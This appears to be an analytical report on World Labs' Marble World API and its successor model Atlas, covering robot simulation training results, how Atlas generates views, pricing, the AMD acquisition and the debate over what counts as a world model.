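Two small robot arms under an overhead camera had to set out tableware, open a microwave and fold a cloth. For each training method, the arms attempted each task 20 times in new surroundings and 20 times with new objects. The table shows average success across the three tasks.

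| Training demonstrations | New surroundings | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 simulated, in a copy of the real scene | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real, 50 in varied scenes | 53% | 38% |
| 50 real, 50 with varied objects | 40% | 45% |
| 50 real, 50 with varied scenes and objects | 55% | 48% |

The robot learned about as much from 50 simulated demonstrations as from 50 real ones, though it didn't learn very well from either. Adding varied scenes helped more than adding copies of the same one. When the researchers supplemented the 50 real demonstrations with 50 simulated in an exact copy of the real scene, success in new surroundings stayed at 33%.

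The row with varied scenes is the best measure of Marble's contribution. An earlier version of the paper, *From Seeing to Simulating* by Lu, Shen and colleagues, shows that the researchers varied the scenes with prompts, such as one asking for grey-blue cabinets and terrazzo countertops. These scenes raised success in new surroundings from 37% with 100 real demonstrations to 53%, but barely helped with new objects. To handle those, the robot needed to practise with different objects, which came from the researchers' own library.

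Marble's advantage over a simpler method is less certain because the difference between them could easily be luck. Randomly changing lighting and textures led to 29 successes in 60 attempts in new surroundings, compared with 33 for varying scenes and objects.

The earlier paper also tested much more simulated practice. A robot trained on 50 real demonstrations alone set out tableware in 10% of attempts when both the surroundings and the objects were new. Adding 1,000 varied simulated demonstrations raised this to 85%, a large gain even for a test with only 20 attempts. But the comparison with random lighting and textures used only 50 simulated demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much of the gain with 1,000 required generated rooms.

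### How many scenes a robot needs

In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), Choi, Wang and colleagues at the technology company Horizon Robotics measured what each additional scene contributes. They used a different generator, EmbodiedGen, which also makes the movable objects. They started with a policy trained on real recordings and trained it further in simulation by trial and error. The task was to pick up one object and place it on another.

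They then tested the policies in 50 generated scenes that they had not used for training. Policies trained in one scene succeeded 53% of the time. This rose to 72% with ten scenes and 78% with 25, but training in 50 scenes brought almost no further gain. Total practice was the same each time, so more scenes meant less practice in each. A longer training run might have made better use of the extra scenes.

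A policy trained in three hand-built scenes succeeded 97% of the time there but only 36% of the time in the generated scenes. Part of that drop may come from the difference in style between hand-built and generated scenes. Policies trained in three generated scenes succeeded 47% of the time in the hand-built ones.

Practice in 100 generated scenes raised a real robot's success from 26 of 120 attempts to 90 of 120. This is strong evidence that a robot can use what it learns in generated scenes in the real world. It doesn't show that generated scenes are better than hand-built ones for this purpose, because the researchers tested only the original policy and the one trained in generated scenes on the real robot.

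If Marble rooms followed the same pattern, a team might need 25 to 50 kitchens instead of 200. Generating 50 standard worlds from text costs about $63 at July 2026 prices, far less than paying staff to add objects and tasks to them.

### SceniX and World Labs' own robot results

World Labs moved further into robotics by buying SceniX, a robotics and simulation company. It announced the purchase on July 21 without giving a price (World Labs, 2026). SceniX co-founder Yunzhu Li is an assistant professor at Columbia University, according to the introduction to *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026).

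A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented SceniX's "real-to-sim-to-real" method. The team records a real task, including the robot, cameras, surroundings, objects and demonstrations, and rebuilds it in simulation. To check the copy, it plays the same movements on the real and simulated robots and compares the results. It then varies the simulated task, trains a policy in simulation and transfers it to the real robot.

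World Labs reports that five policies each ran for an hour on real robots without human help:

| Task | Robot |
|---|---|
| Routing a power cord around a refrigerator | RB-Y1 |
| Routing, plugging in and unplugging cables | YAM |
| Moving test tubes | Flexiv |
| Picking single markers from a pile | xArm |
| Picking single pencils from a pile | xArm |

Another policy packed boxes with a two-armed ALOHA robot and kept working when the lighting changed. World Labs says it trained all these policies with no real-world data, though building the simulations required recordings of the real tasks.

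Cables and cluttered piles are harder to simulate than a cup on a plate, so these demonstrations are impressive. But World Labs doesn't say how many attempts the robots made in each hour, how many scenes were used in training or what the success rate was for any task. It says in its introduction that the robots can work reliably "for hours", but the longest run it describes lasted one hour.

World Labs also claims to have the first policies trained entirely in simulation that transfer directly across diverse robots and tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026), published the month before, described robots that trained in automatically generated scenes and then worked in the real world without further training. Whether World Labs was first therefore depends on how diverse the robots and tasks need to be.

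These results are not evidence about the World API. The post credits a "generative world modeling system" and doesn't say that Marble made any of the scenes. An API customer receives a room, without the measured objects or the checks against a real robot.

### What matching success rates would show

World Labs also used the ALOHA robot to test whether simulation can predict real performance. The robot passed a cube from one hand to the other. The team tested each checkpoint, a saved stage of a policy's training, 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality. Half the attempts used cube positions outside the range covered in training. World Labs reports that policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. It charts the results but doesn't state the success rates or a correlation in the text.

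The small number of real attempts limits this test. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would usually score between 69% and 91% in 50 real attempts, but between about 77% and 83% in 1,000 simulated ones. The real results can't reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by only a few points.

Researchers often summarise such comparisons with the Pearson correlation, r. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, define it as follows, where R is a policy's real score, S is its simulated score, and a bar marks the average over all policies:

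r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The value of r is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Lu and colleagues found an r of 0.91 for their Marble-based scenes, using four types of policy at four levels of difficulty. Jain and colleagues found an average of 0.9 in six scenes they scanned from video. With correlations this high, a team can discard weak policies in simulation and test only the promising ones on the real robot.

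However, a high correlation doesn't mean the simulated success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, but 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in simulation. The correlation is 1, yet a team that expected 90% from its best policy would get 60%.

The simulator can also rank the wrong policy first. Suppose policies A, B and C score 30%, 60% and 70% in reality, but 35%, 75% and 65% in simulation. The simulator ranks B above C, yet the correlation is still 0.88. Jain and colleagues therefore also measure ranking errors. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest difference in real scores. They then average these differences across all policies. In this example, the differences are 0 points for A and 10 points each for B and C, for an average of 6.7.

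The 0.91 correlation that Lu and colleagues report may partly reflect the mix of easy and hard tests. If unfamiliar objects make every policy worse in both simulation and reality, the simulated and real scores will tend to correlate even if the simulated scores can't show which of two good policies is better.

A correlation also applies only to the kinds of task tested. Jain and colleagues used the simulator's default contact settings and let users estimate the weight of objects. This was good enough for moving rigid objects, but they warn that they did not test soft objects or complex contact. The scores matched well only after they gave the policies a little extra training on simulated images. In a separate test that combined real movement with simulated images, they found that differences in appearance were the main source of error.

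### Are Marble's worlds "physically plausible"?

World Labs uses this phrase for worlds from the API. A scene deserves it only if it behaves correctly under force and has the right look and shape. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, lists measures of appearance and shape separately from measures of physical behaviour, such as whether objects stay upright under gravity. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), which builds simulated worlds for training a robot with dexterous hands, also treats appearance, shape and physical interaction as separate things to test.

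The evidence is strongest for how realistic the worlds look. Lu and colleagues' robot learned about as well from simulated demonstrations in a Marble copy as from real ones, so the images were close enough to reality for those tasks. But their camera looked down from above. Many robots have a wrist camera that moves close to the counter, where Marble's splats can look blurred.

The evidence on shape is mixed. Lu and colleagues had to flatten the work surface, and they warn that generated shapes often have faults away from the panorama's centre. But when they ran the same navigation policy in a real multi-room space and its simulated copy, the two paths were less than 30 cm apart on average, after allowing for differences in timing. That match is close enough to be useful for a robot crossing a room, but a 30 cm error is too large for a robot picking up a cup.

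There is no comparable evidence that Marble's scenes behave correctly under force. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the microwave opened because the researchers had imported one with a working hinge, and the cloth folded because they had added software that simulates fabric. *SceneSmith* (2026) presents a generator of indoor scenes with separate objects. It tests whether those objects overlap by more than a millimetre and whether they stay still during five seconds of simulated gravity. A Marble kitchen loaded as one fixed mesh would pass the gravity test because nothing in it can fall.

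World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) describes renderers as models that aim for visual plausibility over physical accuracy, and warns that their outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". The warning applies only partly to Marble's worlds, because they come with a collision mesh as well as a picture.

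## What did Atlas and the sale to AMD change?

Between September and December 2026, World Labs released Atlas, a newer model than Marble, and became part of the chip maker AMD. World Labs does not appear to have announced an end date for the World API, but it now directs new developers to Atlas. The Atlas tools give developers more control over cameras and layout than the World API, but a full splat scene probably costs three to four times as much.

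| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | World Labs announces Atlas and opens it to selected partners |
| September 28, 2026 | AMD agrees to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares |
| November 12, 2026 | Atlas opens to everyone, with web tools and a developer API |
| November 16, 2026 | AMD announces that the purchase is complete |
| December 8, 2026 | Date on World Labs' technical report on Atlas |
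| Early 2027 | World Labs plans to release Atlas's code and weights |

### One model for copying and inventing

World Labs built Atlas to copy real places and invent new ones by the same method. Atlas has to invent little when working from a hundred photographs of a house, and almost everything when working from a one-sentence description. In its technical report, World Labs treats these as two ends of one scale because both are problems of view synthesis, which means producing the picture a camera would take from a position where nobody took one.

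In one of its September examples, World Labs gave Atlas a single ground-level photo of a garden and asked for a view from the air. Atlas copied the garden and invented the rest. With a second photo, it also copied the cottage next to the garden but still invented the house to the left. A third photo, of that house, let it copy the last part of the scene. World Labs says two or three images are typically enough for a faithful copy, but that depends on what the images show, and here each photo covered a different part of the scene.

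Marble's second stage may work only from a panorama. Atlas, by contrast, keeps the customer's pictures available while it generates each new view.

### How Atlas generates a view

Suppose a customer supplies two photographs of a kitchen and asks for three new views. Atlas generates the first new view from the two photographs, the second from the photographs and the first new view, and the third from all four earlier pictures. If the first new view shows a blue kettle behind the door, the next one should show the same kettle. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. In general, for k supplied pictures and n pictures in all:

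p(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₖ) = p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a picture, and p is the probability the model assigns to the pictures before the bar, given those after it. The requested camera positions also affect every term.

Atlas makes each view by diffusion. World Labs uses a form called rectified flow, which in its standard version mixes a clean picture x with random noise ε along a straight line:

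zₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

The mixture zₜ is pure noise at t = 1 and only the picture at t = 0. During training, the model receives zₜ and learns to estimate the direction of the line, ε − x. To generate a picture, it starts at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a short step against the estimated direction.

For example, one number in a picture might have a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. Halfway along the line, the mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2. Moving back by 0.5 gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value. A real model's early estimates are rough, so it takes several steps. More steps usually produce a better picture but take longer. Atlas does this on a compressed version of the picture, which contains fewer numbers than the full-pixel version.

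#### The attention mask

Atlas is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots. It divides its input into small pieces called tokens and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them. An attention mask determines which tokens can receive information from which others.

Atlas uses a block-causal mask, in which each picture is one block. Every token can use its own block and all earlier blocks, but not later ones. In the kitchen example, the patch of the fourth picture that shows the sink can use the rest of that picture and everything in the first three, but nothing in the fifth.

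This rule also reduces computation. For each token, attention calculates keys and values, two sets of numbers that other tokens use. Because earlier pictures never use information from later ones, their keys and values stay the same as the sequence grows, so Atlas can calculate them once and store them. If the fifth picture takes 20 denoising steps, the model doesn't have to process the first four pictures 20 times.

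#### Teacher forcing and diffusion forcing

A model learns best from training that resembles its later use. An earlier method called diffusion forcing adds a different amount of noise to each picture in a training sequence, and the model learns to produce each picture using the noisy versions of those before it. But when Atlas generates the fifth kitchen view, the first four are already clean, so a model trained by diffusion forcing would have to work from clean pictures after training on noisy ones.

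World Labs used teacher forcing instead. Training uses a clean copy and a noisy copy of every picture, and each noisy copy draws on the clean copies of the earlier pictures. One round takes about as much computing as two rounds of diffusion forcing, since every picture appears twice.

Teacher forcing has its own known weakness. The model trains with real earlier pictures, but when it is used, some of the earlier pictures are ones it generated. If it gives the kettle two spouts in one view, later views may repeat the mistake.

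### Cameras and scale

Atlas requires the position from which each picture was taken and the position for the next one. World Labs provides these through a camera encoding called RICE, which turns a camera's properties into numbers the model can use. RICE handles cameras that don't follow the ordinary pinhole model, in which straight lines in the room stay straight in the picture. Fisheye lenses, for example, make those lines curve.

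Each image can also have a timestamp, with or without a camera position. This lets World Labs train on large collections of pictures and video, and separates movement through space from movement through time. A user could freeze a skateboarder in mid-air by keeping the timestamp fixed and moving the camera. World Labs filmed its demonstrations of this effect with three to five phones and action cameras.

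A single photograph leaves the size of the scene open. It could show a real kitchen or a perfect doll's house, and the two look identical until the camera moves. When the camera moves sideways by a distance b, an object at distance Z shifts across the picture by

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. For a picture 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, f is 640. Moving the camera by 10 cm shifts a cupboard two metres away by 32 pixels. In a doll's house at a tenth of the size, the cupboard is 20 cm away and shifts by 320 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width. The same photograph and the same instruction to move 10 cm therefore have two very different correct answers.

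World Labs resolves this with what it calls scale anchors. World API customers face a related problem after generation, when they have to convert Marble's arbitrary units into metres.

### From pictures to 3D

World Labs first trained Atlas on images and video, which it says gave the model an implicit understanding of 3D. It then trained the model further on smaller depth datasets to create Atlas-3D, which can also produce depth maps and Gaussian splats. Atlas predicts a depth map in one step but generates pictures through repeated denoising, probably because a picture usually has one correct depth map, whereas the unseen side of a kitchen could look many different ways.

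To make a 3D scene from one photograph, Atlas generates new views and estimates the distances in them. It combines these into a cloud of 3D points, fills the gaps and turns the cloud into splats. The result has the same form as Marble's, so existing splat viewers can draw it. Rubloff's *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* contrasts Atlas with World Labs' Real-Time Frame Model from 2025, which also generated each frame from earlier ones but had no explicit 3D shape to export.

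The final model has 14 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. World Labs trained it on sequences of up to 128 views at 1,280 by 720 pixels. The company also advertises one-minute videos at 1440p, which are longer and higher in resolution than the training sequences. At 24 frames a second, a minute of video has 1,440 frames, more than 11 times as many as the longest training sequences.

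### How well Atlas performs

World Labs ran or commissioned all the main published tests of Atlas, and Mohapatra's attempt to test its API produced no score.

#### Following a camera path

In September, World Labs compared Atlas with five video generators. Each trial used one starting image and a camera path of one to three standard film movements, such as a pan (turning the camera) or a truck (moving it sideways). Outside raters chose the video that better followed the path.

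| Rival model | Share of votes for Atlas |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% |
| FLUX 3 | 93% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% |

Atlas received the exact path as camera data, while the rival models, which don't accept camera data, received a description in film terms, such as "truck left, then crane up." That description doesn't specify how far or how fast the camera should move, so a rival could follow it and still miss the path. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the rivals.

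The test supports the claim that exact camera input is useful, and a director who needs a particular shot will care more about that than about fairness to the other models. It is poor evidence that Atlas understands space better. Atlas's lead grew as the paths became more complex, as one would expect if the text descriptions were losing more of the detail. The raters weren't choosing the better-looking video, so a 94% share of votes doesn't mean that people prefer Atlas's pictures to Seedance's.

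#### Recovering shapes

The second test measured 3D reconstruction. Each model received several images with their camera positions and had to place every pixel at a point in space. The score is the average distance between the predicted and true points, relative to how far away the true point is. An error of 2.5% is about 10 cm for a wall four metres away.

World Labs reran five recent specialist models under the same conditions. The table compares Atlas with whichever of the five did best on each set of scenes.

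| Test set | Typical content | Atlas | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D | Buildings, indoors and out | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI | Streets seen from a car | 6.00% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD | Rooms | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes | Rooms | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet | Rooms | 1.24% | 1.57% |

Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven sets, though the difference on KITTI is negligible. Its average error across all seven was 2.53%, compared with 2.87% for the best single rival. For the wall at four metres, the difference is just over a centimetre. More impressively, a model designed mainly to generate pictures did at least as well as models made only for measuring shapes.

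This comparison is fairer than the rater test because all the models performed the same task. However, it covers only surfaces that appear in the input, not unseen ones such as the back of a sofa. The models also received the camera positions, which someone with a few phone snapshots would first have to estimate.

In the technical report, World Labs also tests Atlas on new views, comparing generated pictures with real ones. It reports that Atlas beat earlier methods in nearly every setting, with many input images or few. Neither set of tests includes Marble, so the results don't show how much a World API customer would gain by switching to Atlas.

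### Viewfinder and Chisel

Viewfinder and Chisel are the main web tools for Atlas. Viewfinder starts with pictures, while Chisel starts with a layout.

In Viewfinder, the user places a photograph in a 3D workspace, moves the camera and pays to render the view from there. Each new view takes about a minute, according to *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026), a hands-on review from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The camera has to change position, not just turn, because the tool estimates depth from how near and far objects shift relative to each other. Once there are enough views, the user can make a video or convert them into splats, which takes about 15 minutes. Viewfinder accepts up to 64 inputs for copying a real place, compared with eight images in the World API's reconstruction mode.

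Chisel is for users who need objects, such as a sofa, in particular places. An AI agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the launch version, builds a plain 3D model of the scene from simple shapes. Film and game designers call this a greybox. The user can adjust it by typing instructions, and Atlas then adds the materials, lighting and style.

The reviewer asked for a steep alley in Chongqing on a stormy night, with neon signs and a train passing through a building. Chisel made a reference picture in about a minute. The agent then spent about 30 minutes building the greybox, which included 38 stone steps, ten apartment buildings and three train carriages. It checked for floating objects and blocked camera views, and repaired a railway pier that was hanging 8.25 metres above the ground. Atlas then rendered the scene from 12 camera positions in one batch.

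Atlas accepts depth maps as input, and World Labs presents Chisel as a way to change a room's style while keeping its walls in place. World Labs' launch demonstration doesn't include a measurement of how far the walls move, though it would be easy to make one. The World API's depth panoramas are only a partial equivalent to Atlas's depth-map input, because a request for a world can't include a depth map.

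The remaining two tools are smaller. Relight adds new lighting and shadows to a splat scene, and Splats to Mesh converts splats into a textured mesh for game engines.

Hang Chu of Viggle, which makes a rival model called JST-2, published a side-by-side comparison with Atlas. Chu argued that JST-2 generates 3D content directly, while Atlas has to make views first and then spend extra time turning them into splats. Chu had a product to promote, but Atlas's 15-minute wait supports the point about time, since Marble produces a complete scene in about five minutes.

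### The two APIs compared

The Atlas developer API lets other software use the model. World Labs also connects Atlas to Blender, the free 3D graphics program, and to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. 爱范儿 reported that World Labs co-founder Ben Mildenhall said when introducing the release that agents build rough geometry and Atlas controls the final picture.

The table uses the launch limits and prices of the Atlas web tools, which may differ from those of its API.

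| | World API | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images, a panorama or a video | Up to 64 inputs in Viewfinder; Chisel also takes text, documents, web pages and 3D models |
| Main control | Choice of prompt and pictures | Exact camera positions and room layout |
| Output | Splats, panorama and collider mesh | Single views, video or splats |
| Visible mesh | Separate export, $2.80 | Separate conversion to a GLB file |
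| Time for a splat scene | About 5 minutes | About 15 minutes, after rendering views |
| Price of a splat scene | 1,500 to 1,600 credits for a standard world | 5,000 credits |

The World API suits a program that needs to generate many complete scenes unattended. One request produces a scene and its collider mesh. With Atlas, a game studio would have to make splats and then convert them before a character could stand on the floor. Atlas suits a person or coding agent who wants to choose the shots and correct the layout along the way.

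### What an Atlas credit costs

The credit figures in the table can't be compared directly. A dollar buys 1,250 World API credits, but World Labs may use a different rate for Atlas.

*World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) recommends checking the rate card inside the platform, because World Labs had not published full Atlas prices on its official site. Foroudian also mentions outside reports of $5 for a full splat scene but couldn't confirm them. At 5,000 credits a scene, that price implies 1,000 credits to the dollar. If Atlas instead used the World API's rate, the scene would cost $4.

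| Atlas item | Credits | At 1,000 per dollar | At 1,250 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view in Viewfinder | 50 | $0.05 | $0.04 |
| A set of views in Chisel | 160 | $0.16 | $0.13 |
| A full splat scene | 5,000 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| A million tokens written by Chisel's agent | 10,000 | $10.00 | $8.00 |

At either rate, a full Atlas scene costs more than three times as much as a standard Marble world generated from text, which costs $1.26. Generating fifty kitchens for a robotics team would cost $200 to $250 with Atlas and about $63 with the World API. The Atlas total would be higher if the team also had to pay for the views it rendered before making each set of splats.

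Atlas is cheaper for someone who needs only a few pictures. One standard Marble world costs as much as about 25 Atlas views at five cents each, or 31 at four cents. A film-maker who wants six stills of a café would pay 30 cents or less. One who wants to try a hundred camera positions would spend less by buying one Marble world and looking around it for free.

New Atlas users received 10,000 free credits at launch, enough for 200 views, or two full scenes if the user renders no extra views first. Existing World API credits may not work on Atlas, since World Labs already keeps them separate from credits for the Marble app.

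### Are Marble and the World API still available?

World Labs appears to have published no retirement notice for either one. Its list of announcements, *Research & Insights*, still includes the World API's launch, and its July price list offered credits without limiting them to existing customers. There also appears to be no notice closing the service to new users, though the lack of one is weaker evidence than a statement that the service will stay open.

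World Labs' website has shifted its emphasis toward Atlas. When the company announced the AMD deal on September 28, the "API" link on the announcement page led to the World API's platform. By mid-November, the same link on the home page led to the Atlas developer pages, and the main button was an invitation to build with Atlas. The footer still read "Build the future with Marble", above a link for learning about Atlas.

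World Labs said in September that Atlas would "power future versions of Marble", which suggests the company meant to keep Marble as a product and replace its model. If it does the same for the World API, customers might get better worlds from the same kind of request, but those worlds could also look different, take longer to generate or cost more. None of the four model names in the World API's documentation refers to Atlas.

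A developer with a working product has no announced deadline for moving to the other API. A developer starting a new product has more reason to hesitate, because World Labs can withdraw the service under its terms and has put its newest work on the other API. Keeping the code that requests worlds separate from the code that displays them would make a later switch easier, since both services can supply SPZ files.

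### Why AMD bought World Labs

Before buying World Labs, AMD had invested in the company and had worked with it since 2025 to train and run World Labs' models on AMD chips. In *Investing in World Labs* (March 2026), AMD argued that the most important AI systems of the next decade would work with 3D environments.

AMD paid $8.2 billion for World Labs, entirely in shares. That is between six and seven times the roughly $1.23 billion that World Labs had raised. World Labs (2026) expected the deal to close by the end of the year. AMD announced the deal's completion on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026), four days after Atlas opened to the public.

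Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to chief executive Lisa Su. World Labs had said that Justin Johnson and Mildenhall would keep leading its team alongside Li.

AMD's stated reason for buying World Labs has more to do with chips than with selling 3D scenes. *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that AMD wanted researchers who could help it design hardware, software and systems around new kinds of model. Chips take years to develop, so it helps a designer to know early what models will need. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the deal as also a move against Nvidia, AMD's larger rival, which has its own world models and is expanding in robotics.

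World Labs said it gained scale, reach and a closer connection to hardware. Li wrote that without a focused hardware effort, AI is "hobbled in efficiency". The need for computing power is credible, because World Labs found that Atlas improved each time the company trained a larger version with more computing. It expects the next models to improve in the same way.

Neither company's stated reasons for the sale depend on the World API. At $1.26 a world, the API would have to sell about 6.5 billion worlds to take in what AMD paid. AMD might keep the API running to learn what developers do with 3D models, or it might decide that Atlas serves that purpose better.

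The sale also puts World Labs in competition with Nvidia, whose Isaac Sim software its robotics customers use. Isaac Sim was the first simulator World Labs named when it launched the World API. Marble's worlds come as ordinary files, so customers can keep loading them into Isaac Sim without an agreement between the two companies. Nvidia may, however, have less reason to keep its Marble tutorial up to date.

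### The planned open release

World Labs plans to release Atlas's code and weights (the model's learned parameters) in early 2027, which would let people run the model on their own computers. AMD and World Labs present the release as part of a wider commitment to open models. It also fits AMD's business, because people who run a model themselves need chips.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, 14 billion parameters take up 28 GB, plus memory for the pictures. A gaming graphics card with 24 GB can't hold that much unless someone compresses the weights, but a single data-centre chip could. A robotics company could then generate views itself, without paying per frame or sending pictures of its factory to World Labs.

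World Labs didn't specify a licence when it announced the plan. A permissive licence would let outside researchers test Atlas freely. The terms for World Labs' paid services forbid benchmarking, and a restrictive licence could do the same or limit commercial use. The company also hasn't promised to release Marble, so World API customers may still be unable to inspect the model that makes their worlds.

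## Is a fixed 3D scene a world model?

A Marble world can show what someone would see if they stepped to the left, but not what would happen if they pushed a door. Whether that makes it a world model depends on the definition. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, a world model predicts what happens next when an agent acts. By that definition, a fixed 3D scene is at best a very limited world model, because the objects in it never react.

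### Where the term comes from

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, World Labs' June 2026 essay on renderers, simulators and planners, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Neural network researchers had taken up the phrase "world model" by the early 1990s, and Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with making it popular.

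The technical meaning comes from a loop that reinforcement learning textbooks have used for decades. An agent, such as a person or a robot, takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, which includes everything in it, seen or unseen. The agent then receives an observation, a partial view of the new state, and chooses its next action. In symbols:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(s | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ p(o | sₜ₊₁)

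Here s is the state, a is the action, o is the observation, and the subscript is the step number. In a kitchen, the state includes the angle of the door and the plates inside a closed cupboard, while the observation is only what the camera captures.

The dispute is mostly about the first line. A Marble world comes with no rule for getting from one state to the next, so the scene, S, stays the same and only the camera position, c, changes:

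oₜ = draw(S, cₜ)

A fixed scene still predicts what the user will see after moving. If the user steps left, the viewing software calculates the new camera position and draws the view from there. A Marble scene therefore fits the reinforcement learning definition of a world model for one kind of action, moving the viewer. Different software has to supply the rules for any other action.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a more demanding definition. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes world models as systems that let agents predict both how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it. This would include predicting how a fire spreads when nobody intervenes.

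The two approaches already differed in December 2024, when World Labs showed its first scenes and, two days later, Google DeepMind announced Genie 2. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article on Genie 2, observed that the model served as both a graphics engine and a physics engine. World Labs left physics, the player's character and the rules of the game to other software.

### World Labs' answer

World Labs sorts world models by what they output. A renderer outputs observations in the form of pictures for people to look at. A simulator outputs a state that both people and programs can work with. A planner takes an observation and a goal, and outputs actions. The company classes Genie 3 and its own Real-Time Frame Model as renderers because they do not explicitly represent 3D structure. It calls Marble its "first move" into simulation because Marble supplies collision meshes as well as splats.

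Marble fits only part of World Labs' description of a simulator. The company first writes that a simulator's output is "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful", which would make good geometry sufficient, but in the next sentence it requires sound geometry, physics and dynamics together. Marble supplies only the geometry, so it would be more accurate to call it a generator of scenes for simulators. Calling Marble a simulator suits World Labs, which ranks simulation as the most consequential of the three functions and puts its main rival in another category.

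*3D as code* (2026), which World Labs published three months earlier, makes a fuller case for stored scenes. Someone who wants a million numbers sorted could ask a chatbot to write out the sorted list or to write a program to sort them. The program is better because it gives the same result every time, and people can read, test and reuse it. World Labs argues that a 3D scene has the same advantages over a model that generates each frame. A designer can open the scene and move a wall, a physics engine can use its surfaces, and two players can meet in the same room because their computers load the same file.

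A frame-by-frame model instead turns the history and the latest action directly into the next picture. In the purest version, its only record of the world is a set of temporary values inside the network. World Labs objects that such a model handles actions inside the world, such as kicking a ball, the same way as edits from outside, such as deleting a wall, even though only the actions should have to obey physics. A developer would then have little assurance that the ball will obey physics, or that the same kick will have the same result twice.

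The comparison with code overstates what a Marble scene can do in one respect. A Marble kitchen contains no instructions, so it is closer to the list of numbers than to the sorting program. A simulator that loads the kitchen has nothing to move until someone adds objects and rules.

World Labs partly concedes this. It writes that a world model becomes truly useful when it runs over time, which requires a record of what exists, rules for how things change and a way to draw the result. Marble supplies the record and Spark can draw it, but the customer must get the rules elsewhere. World Labs calls simulation engines the "chips" that run its 3D code, but thinks future models will probably be able to build custom logic that suits their needs better than today's off-the-shelf engines.

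### The case for generating every frame

Parker-Holder and Fruchter accept that Gaussian splats also produce consistent places to explore, but write that Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" because the model creates each frame from the description and the user's actions. In *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher gives the example of a ball on the floor that starts rolling when the user bumps into it, with no game engine running in the background. A Marble customer would have to separate the ball from the floor, assign it a mass and write a rule for it, none of which Genie requires.

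Frame-by-frame models can also learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two members of the Genie team, explains that the model learns how a world changes when the user presses a button to move. World Labs acknowledges that 3D data with shapes, materials and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. This scarcity is a serious problem for its approach, because a model can't easily learn how doors swing from static rooms.

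Genie's makers also see an advantage in mixing actions with edits, which World Labs criticises. A user can type in a change of weather or a new character while the world is running. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that this gives AI agents more "what if" situations to practise in. A robot could meet a spill in the kitchen that nobody built beforehand. World Labs' objection matters more when a team needs to repeat exactly the same spill to compare two robots.

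*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on October 27, 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) describes this as a hybrid in which Gemini plans events and Genie generates them. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should start and people should react. That Google added a planner suggests that predicting the next frame was not enough to keep such events in order.

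Genie 4 reached subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026), and developers got access through the Gemini API a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Genie 4 generates 720p video at 24 frames a second. 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) reports that the picture responds to a key press after about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection, and to a typed change after one or two seconds. The key-press delay, about 5 to 12 frames, would be too long for a fast game but acceptable for walking around a garden.

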